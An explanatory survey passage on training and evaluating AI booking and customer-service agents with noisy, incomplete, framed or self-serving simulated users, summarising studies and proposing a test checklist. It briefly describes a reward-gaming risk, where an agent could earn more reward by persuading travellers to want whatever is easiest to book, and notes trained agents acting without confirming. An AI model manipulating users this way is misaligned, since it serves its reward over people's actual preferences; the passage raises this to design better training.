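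In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed that training a model to copy the exact Bayesian assistant works better than training it on true preferences. The model trained to copy agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. This measure favours the first model, since it had learned from the assistant's recommendations. But it was also better at being unsure when the assistant was unsure, and when it was wrong, it leaned towards the assistant's second choice.

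The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity and put them into the exact utility formula. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, but from 69% to 78% for the other model, so the other model had information about the traveller that it wasn't using.

The exact Bayesian assistant assumes that every choice is correct, so a model trained to copy it doesn't learn to handle mistakes. A developer could give the assistant a lapse rate and have the simulated travellers make mistakes at the same rate, although Tsvilodub and colleagues did not train models this way.

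### When part of the answer is missing

In longer conversations, an agent also has to learn which of its questions helped. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not Every User Says It All*, using two sets of simulated customer-service tasks. The τ²-bench tasks involve a retail company, and the ToolWOZ tasks involve booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

A language model played the customer. A program replaced each of the customer's sentences with the word "inaudible", with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%. The program didn't show the customer which sentences it had replaced. The researchers chose this method because asking the model to be vague might also have changed the customer's preferences or how it behaved.

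The table shows success rates for an agent with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Sentences hidden in training | τ²-bench, none hidden | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, none hidden | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

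Hiding 40% of the sentences lowered the τ²-bench score of the agent trained on complete replies by 12.7 percentage points. Training on incomplete replies didn't reliably recover any of this loss. The best result on ToolWOZ, 77.1%, is only 2.5 points above the agent trained on complete replies, and three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing different shares of hidden sentences in training, or raising the share gradually, also gave no gain beyond noise.

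Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On ToolWOZ, adding a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask questions five times as often after a masked reply. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent but fell by 1.2 points for the agent trained on complete replies.

Bao and colleagues then revisited 150 places in ToolWOZ conversations where the agent seemed to have missed a necessary detail. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%, and telling the agent which booking fields were empty recovered 14%. The agent could ask, but it couldn't tell which missing detail the task depended on.

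The usual training method, GRPO, doesn't teach this well. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt ended. A question that obtained a missing date gets the same credit as a repeat of a failed search in the same attempt.

STAGPO, the researchers' alternative, assigns some credit turn by turn. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. STAGPO uses these notes to find turns in different attempts that reached the same situation, then compares what happened next:

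extra credit = 0.95^(turns left) × final reward − average of this value in the same situation

(STAGPO also rescales the result and adds it to the ordinary credit.)

Suppose that in four attempts at booking a flight, the agent knows the route and the date but not the latest acceptable arrival time. Two attempts ask for the time and succeed two turns later, for a value of 0.90 each. The other two book at once; one happens to be right, for a value of 1, and the other fails, for a value of 0. The average of the four is 0.70, so each attempt that asks scores 0.20 above average. The attempts that book at once score 0.30 above and 0.70 below, or 0.20 below on average. The agent therefore learns to ask at this point without learning to ask everywhere.

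A two-billion-parameter agent trained with STAGPO succeeded 76.8% of the time on ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences hidden, compared with 72.0% for GRPO. STAGPO's three runs all scored between 75.7% and 77.4%. GRPO's result depended heavily on the training settings, and another GRPO run scored 62.1% with the same masking. The notes alone didn't help, since an agent that wrote the same notes but trained with GRPO, from the same starting point as STAGPO, reached only 60.1%.

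Much of STAGPO's benefit didn't require practice with incomplete answers. In a test that hid 40% of the sentences in replies, the four-billion-parameter agent scored 81.5% if it had trained with the same masking and 80.8% if it had trained on complete replies. The smaller agent scored 76.8% and 72.9%, respectively. STAGPO therefore seems a better way to train agents for long conversations in general. The evidence is weaker on τ²-bench, where the larger agent led the best alternative by one point.

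The study tests missing answers, not false ones. The agent can tell from the word "inaudible" that it has missed something, but it gets no such clue when a traveller gives the wrong arrival time. It would record the time as known, and STAGPO would group that turn with turns in which the time was correct. Bao and colleagues also observed trained agents acting without confirming first, which the reward did not penalise.

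### Graded noise and learned users

A method called NoisyAgent has had more success with imperfect users. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) made simulated users speak ambiguously, change or contradict their requirements, or add irrelevant details. The agent's software tools could also fail or return misleading results. The underlying task stayed the same, so the agent could still complete it.

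NoisyAgent starts training without noise. Later, the agent makes some attempts at each task with noise and some without, and NoisyAgent compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts. When the success rate with noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, NoisyAgent makes the noise more severe and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

On a benchmark with similar noise, this raised an eight-billion-parameter agent's success rate on retail tasks from 31.8% with the method it builds on to 36.4%. A 32-billion-parameter agent's rate rose from 37.7% to 43.2%.

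These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bao and colleagues. NoisyAgent's gains come from training on faulty tools as well as difficult users, and the overall scores don't separate their effects. NoisyAgent also used larger agents and increased the noise only once they could cope with it, whereas Bao and colleagues raised the masking on a fixed schedule.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the user instead of adding faults to an existing model. Chatbots make poor simulated users because they tend to be too clear and cooperative. The model learned from human conversations, some of which came with people's reports of what they were thinking. The researchers then rewarded it for well-timed use of 13 realistic behaviours, such as hiding some criteria, gradually shifting the goal or not cooperating with clarifying questions.

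Agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with each of nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. Their average rose to 31.1 when another model read MIMESIS's private reasoning after each conversation and wrote notes on how the agent could have responded better. Phan and colleagues used these notes only in training. The nine test users were all language models, so the gain may not carry over to people.

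NoisyAgent lets a developer control the kind and amount of noise, which makes it easier to find out what an agent can't handle. MIMESIS can combine several difficult behaviours believably, but gives the developer less control over how often each occurs. It would make sense to start training with controlled faults and add a learned user later.

### A curriculum for fatigue, framing and self-serving answers

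None of these studies trains an agent on answers distorted by fatigue, wording or self-interest, so a curriculum for these problems is only a proposal. The evidence on how people answer suggests what the curriculum should vary.

Fatigue should raise the lapse rate during the session, faster for some simulated travellers than for others. One traveller's rate might start at 5% and rise by two points per question, reaching 45% after 20 questions, while another's might not rise at all. Difficult questions should be more tiring than easy ones. Travellers should also behave differently when tired. Some might tap the first flight, and others might skip questions. An agent that is penalized for each question could then learn to ask the important ones early and stop before the answers become useless.

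To include framing effects, the simulation needs a number for how far wording shifts each traveller's answers, which should be zero for some travellers. Suppose a refundable ticket is better for a traveller by 0.5, and wording shifts the comparison by 1 in either direction. With β = 1, the traveller chooses the refundable ticket 38% of the time when the agent calls the difference a surcharge, and 82% of the time when it calls it a saving. An agent that practised with these simulated travellers could learn to try both wordings before booking.

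The developer should fix the hidden preference before the conversation starts. If the agent's wording could change the preference that its reward is based on, the agent could get a higher reward by persuading travellers to want whatever is easiest to book.

This leaves the travellers who have no settled preference. For them, the developer might reward the agent for showing both descriptions and, if the traveller still can't decide, for choosing the option that is easier to undo. The agent would then learn the developer's view of how to treat an undecided person, and the developer should disclose that.

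To train an agent to handle self-serving answers, the simulation needs a hidden preference for everyone the decision affects, and the agent's reward should depend on all of those preferences. The simulated colleagues also have to adapt to the agent, or it will learn a fixed correction that real colleagues can get around by exaggerating more. The developer could train the simulated colleagues to get the outcomes they prefer, then retrain the agent, and repeat. The agent should also be able to change how the group decides, for example by putting a choice between two flights to a majority vote.

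Training should include many people who answer carefully and honestly, or the agent may learn to distrust everyone. It could introduce faults one at a time, as B-Pref does, and then combine them, because a tired traveller may also be more easily swayed by wording. It could also make each fault more severe as the agent learns to handle it, as NoisyAgent does.

The masking experiments suggest that exposing the agent to bad answers may not be enough, and that it also needs credit for the particular questions that helped. This is easier in a simulation, because the developer knows which answers are false. The developer could compare attempts in which the traveller gave the same false answer, and give more credit to the agent's next question if it uncovered the mistake.

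## Testing an agent with imperfect answers

An agent trained on simulated travellers may have learned only how those travellers behave, so developers need to test it on people or simulations it didn't encounter in training. The test can use hidden preferences, as the training did.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the hidden preferences of, say, 500 simulated travellers and the flights on offer to each. Keep both the same throughout the test.
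2. Run the agent with travellers who answer carefully and honestly.
3. Add one fault at several strengths. Random answers might make up 10%, 20% and then 40% of the total, or a loaded question might shift the comparison between two flights by 0.5, 1 and then 2 units of utility.
4. Add a fault that the agent never met in training, such as travellers who misread one-way fares as return fares.
5. Combine two or more faults.

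The last step matters because faults can make each other worse. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested agents on booking tasks with simulated users who might ask for services the agent couldn't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. GPT-4.1-mini completed 93% of the tasks with cooperative users, 88–91% when users had one of these habits and 76–86% when they had two. For five of the six pairs of habits, the drop was larger than the sum of the two separate drops.

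The main measure is loss, which is how much worse the agent's booking is for the traveller than the best flight available, judged by the hidden preference. The tester should report both the average loss and how often large losses occur, because the average can be good despite a few disastrous bookings.

The tester should also check whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the agent is 90% sure about each of 100 travellers and right about 70 of them, and 60% sure about each of another 100 and right about 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero. Researchers call their average, 10 points, the expected calibration error. Even an agent that is often wrong can hold a fare instead of buying a non-refundable ticket if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

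The number of questions shows how much of the traveller's time the agent used. The tester should also compare the agent with a simple one that believes every answer, using careful, honest travellers for both. If the simple agent has the smaller loss, the other agent's caution is harming people who answer well.

### An agent that only looks robust

The results in the table below are invented. They assume that there are two flights, that the agent's first guess about which is better is right 60% of the time, and that an attentive traveller picks the better one 95% of the time. Random answers are right half the time, and slips are independent.

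| Agent (invented results) | Right bookings, no random answers | 20% random | 40% random | Share of score kept at 40% | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks and books its first guess | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Asks once, but follows only half the answers | 78% | 73% | 69% | 88% | 1 |
| Asks three times and follows the majority | 99% | 95% | 87% | 87% | 3 |
| Asks once and obeys | 95% | 86% | 77% | 81% | 1 |

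The share of its score that an agent keeps when answers get worse is a misleading measure of robustness. The agent that never asks keeps its whole score, and the agent that ignores half the answers keeps the next largest share. But in every condition, including the one with the most random answers, the agent that ignores half the answers does worse than the one that simply obeys. Its score falls less because it makes poor use of good answers. Asking three times gives the best bookings in every condition, and whether that is worth two extra questions depends on the traveller's patience.

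Shim and colleagues, for example, found that on one set of airline and retail tasks, a small model, Qwen3-30B, reached 107.9% of its usual score when users sent incomplete messages, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 99.8%. But Qwen3-30B completed only 30.1% of the tasks, compared with 45.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Finding the truth with real people

Nobody can look up what a real person wants, so a test with people needs a substitute for the hidden preference.

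Researchers can assign each participant a goal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A program then checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state. However, someone following written instructions doesn't have to work out a preference and has nothing to gain by lying. The program's verdict can also be questionable. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

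Detailed instructions also make people sound scripted. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tried to avoid this by revealing the facts of each task piece by piece during the conversation. Paying participants according to the result, as Cason and Plott did with a card worth $2, would give them more reason to care about an assigned goal. Researchers could also test strategic answers by giving two participants conflicting goals and paying each only for achieving their own.

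A second substitute is what people later choose when something is at stake, such as the flight they buy with their own money. But people can repeat the mistake that misled the agent. A traveller who forgets about layovers when answering questions may forget them again when buying a ticket. People's circumstances may also have changed since they answered, or the agent's questions may have influenced what they want.

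Retests show how stable a person's answers are, which limits how well any agent can predict them. If a traveller picks the better flight 88% of the time, an agent with a perfect model of their preferences will still match only 88% of their answers on a retest. Retests can't rule out lying, because a person can give the same false answer both times.

These weaknesses differ, so an agent that recovers assigned goals and also predicts later purchases has better support than one that does either alone.

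### How simulated users differ from people

Most tests use a language model as the user because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of these simulators with human participants, using the same agent and tasks. Their index averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: style, how much information users give at once, how they clarify things and how they react to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it.

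Each behavioural score averages several measures of this form:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which gives a similarity of only 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

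The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all the details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they often suggested another approach instead of complaining. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Simulators also rated the agent too positively. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

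More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human participants lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviours became more realistic and others less so.

The choice of simulator can also change how good an agent appears. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Success on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference of about 9 points. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a difference of 15.2 points with a newer agent and 375 tasks. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, so a tester who doesn't check for this may credit an agent with eliciting information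 it never had to ask for.

Simulators represent some groups of people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, among others, for 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The gap between success with simulated and real users, averaged across levels of task difficulty, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

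Part of both gaps may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. If the agent failed a task in all five runs partly through bad luck, it would probably do better on that task the next time, whoever the user was. This can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for one group, since the tasks were the same.

A high realism score doesn't guarantee a useful simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added ten faults to simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favouring one agent or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores were higher for users told to approve broken work than for unaltered users.

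The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed these measures in response to such failures. Some of the measures still misleadingly made simulated users who stopped too early look more realistic, because the unaltered ones sent more messages than real people do. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tried the behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. Even when every user in the altered group had the same fault, that part of the index ranked the unaltered group higher only 55–61% of the time, depending on the fault; chance would give 50%.

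Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the tester should not rely on the simulated ranking.

### What existing tests leave out

Agents' success rates fell most when Shim and colleagues' simulated difficult users wandered off the subject, dropping by 29% on average relative to cooperative users. A small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded with 92% of cooperative users but only 61% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised its success rate with the latter group to 86%. In all these conversations, however, the simulation ensured that the user eventually gave all the correct information, so an agent could do well by being patient, without ever doubting an answer.

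*ACCORD* (August 2026), a set of shopping and travel tasks, makes the preferences themselves harder to find. It builds on Qian, Liu and colleagues' *UserBench* (2025), in which simulated travellers hint at their preferences gradually but truthfully. *ACCORD* includes preferences that users mention only when asked, preferences they will compromise on, and preferences that no available option can meet. It also includes triggered preferences, which users form only after the agent mentions a relevant feature, such as a meal on board.

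Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. Newer models may do better. In shopping, triggered preferences were by far the hardest. Agents scored 0.09–0.30 out of 1 on them, compared with 0.71–0.84 on preferences they could ask about. In travel, triggered preferences were about as hard as preferences that no option could meet. Prompting the agents to think about their uncertainty did not consistently help.

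A triggered preference resembles a constructed one because both depend on what the agent brings up. But *ACCORD* doesn't test whether describing the same flight differently changes the answer. It also uses a second language model to check that each of the simulated user's replies follows the instructions that user was given. This check is meant to remove random slips and false answers, but a test of robustness would need them.

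*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, from May 2026, makes simulated users more realistic by varying how they communicate while keeping their goals fixed. A program generates personas such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older person, and the researchers improve it by comparing its users' conversations with real ones. In a blind test, 16 judges took these users for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator and 80.0% for real people.

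Agents trained partly with these personas also did better with four difficult types of simulated user absent from training. In 239 conversations with 36 real people, the agent trained this way succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained only with the standard simulator. Each agent had only about 120 conversations, so the gap could be due to chance.

The table shows how these tests cover the four kinds of bad answer. It also includes an experiment from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), which comes closest to testing false answers about preferences.

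| Test | Random slips | Low effort | Effects of wording | Strategic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim and colleagues | Untested | Partly, through terse or unfinished messages | Untested | Untested |
| *ACCORD* | Untested | Untested | Partly, through triggered preferences | Untested |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Untested | Partly, through terse or distracted users | Untested | Untested |
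| Hyk and Saisubramanian | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly, through false answers that don't benefit the user |

Hyk and Saisubramanian's agent records what it learns as short rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and asks for clarification when it starts making more mistakes. In this experiment, the simulated user replied with the opposite of its true preferences and changed its answers from turn to turn. The agent adopted a new rule only if the rule did at least as well as the old ones on the agent's past decisions. Across three sets of tasks, the agent accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes, and this check raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points.

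This check works only because the user lies about preferences but tells the truth about whether each earlier decision was right. The colleague who wants the short flight could lie about both.

Other tests include self-serving users, but those users lie about what they are entitled to. In Nakash, Kour and colleagues' *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), simulated customers try to get benefits that the company's rules don't allow. An agent can often check such claims against rules or records. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 27 agents acted in under a third of cases when the user made a false claim about a record, compared with about two thirds when the user made no claim. The claim apparently gave the agents something to check. An agent can't check a stated preference in the same way, because no record shows, for example, how much a traveller dislikes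 layovers.

No published benchmark appears to have an agent ask about preferences that people misstate for their own benefit. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) suggests how to build one. It gives a simulated voter known preferences, then works out the result of every vote the voter could cast, which shows whether the voter would gain by lying.

For the two colleagues, the tester would have to work out the best lie separately for each agent. The cheap flight is worth 2 to the second colleague, so any claim above 2 by the first colleague works against an agent that adds up the claims, but the claim has to exceed 10 if the agent divides it by five.

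The test should also include an honest counterpart for each dishonest colleague, as *TACT-Bench* (2026) does for customers seeking refunds. If another colleague really values the short flight at 5, the agent that divides by five would count this as 1 and book the cheap flight, leaving the pair worse off by 3. A test with only dishonest colleagues would miss this harm.

### A checklist for claims of robustness

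- Did the tester judge the agent's decisions by a preference fixed in advance, or only by the person's answers and approval?
- Do the results include actual scores with careful, honest people, as well as the share of the score that the agent keeps?
- Which of the four kinds of bad answer did the test contain, and how strong was each fault?
- Did the test include a mixture of faults and at least one fault that was absent from training?
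- When the agent was 90% sure, was it right about 90% of the time?
- How many questions did the agent ask, and would a simpler agent have done as well with the same number?
- Is the improvement larger than the difference between repeated runs?
- Did the agents keep the same ranking with several simulators, and did anyone check that the simulated users followed their instructions?
- Did real people take part, and do the results hold for the groups who will use the agent?
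- If people could gain by lying, did they adapt their lies to this particular agent?
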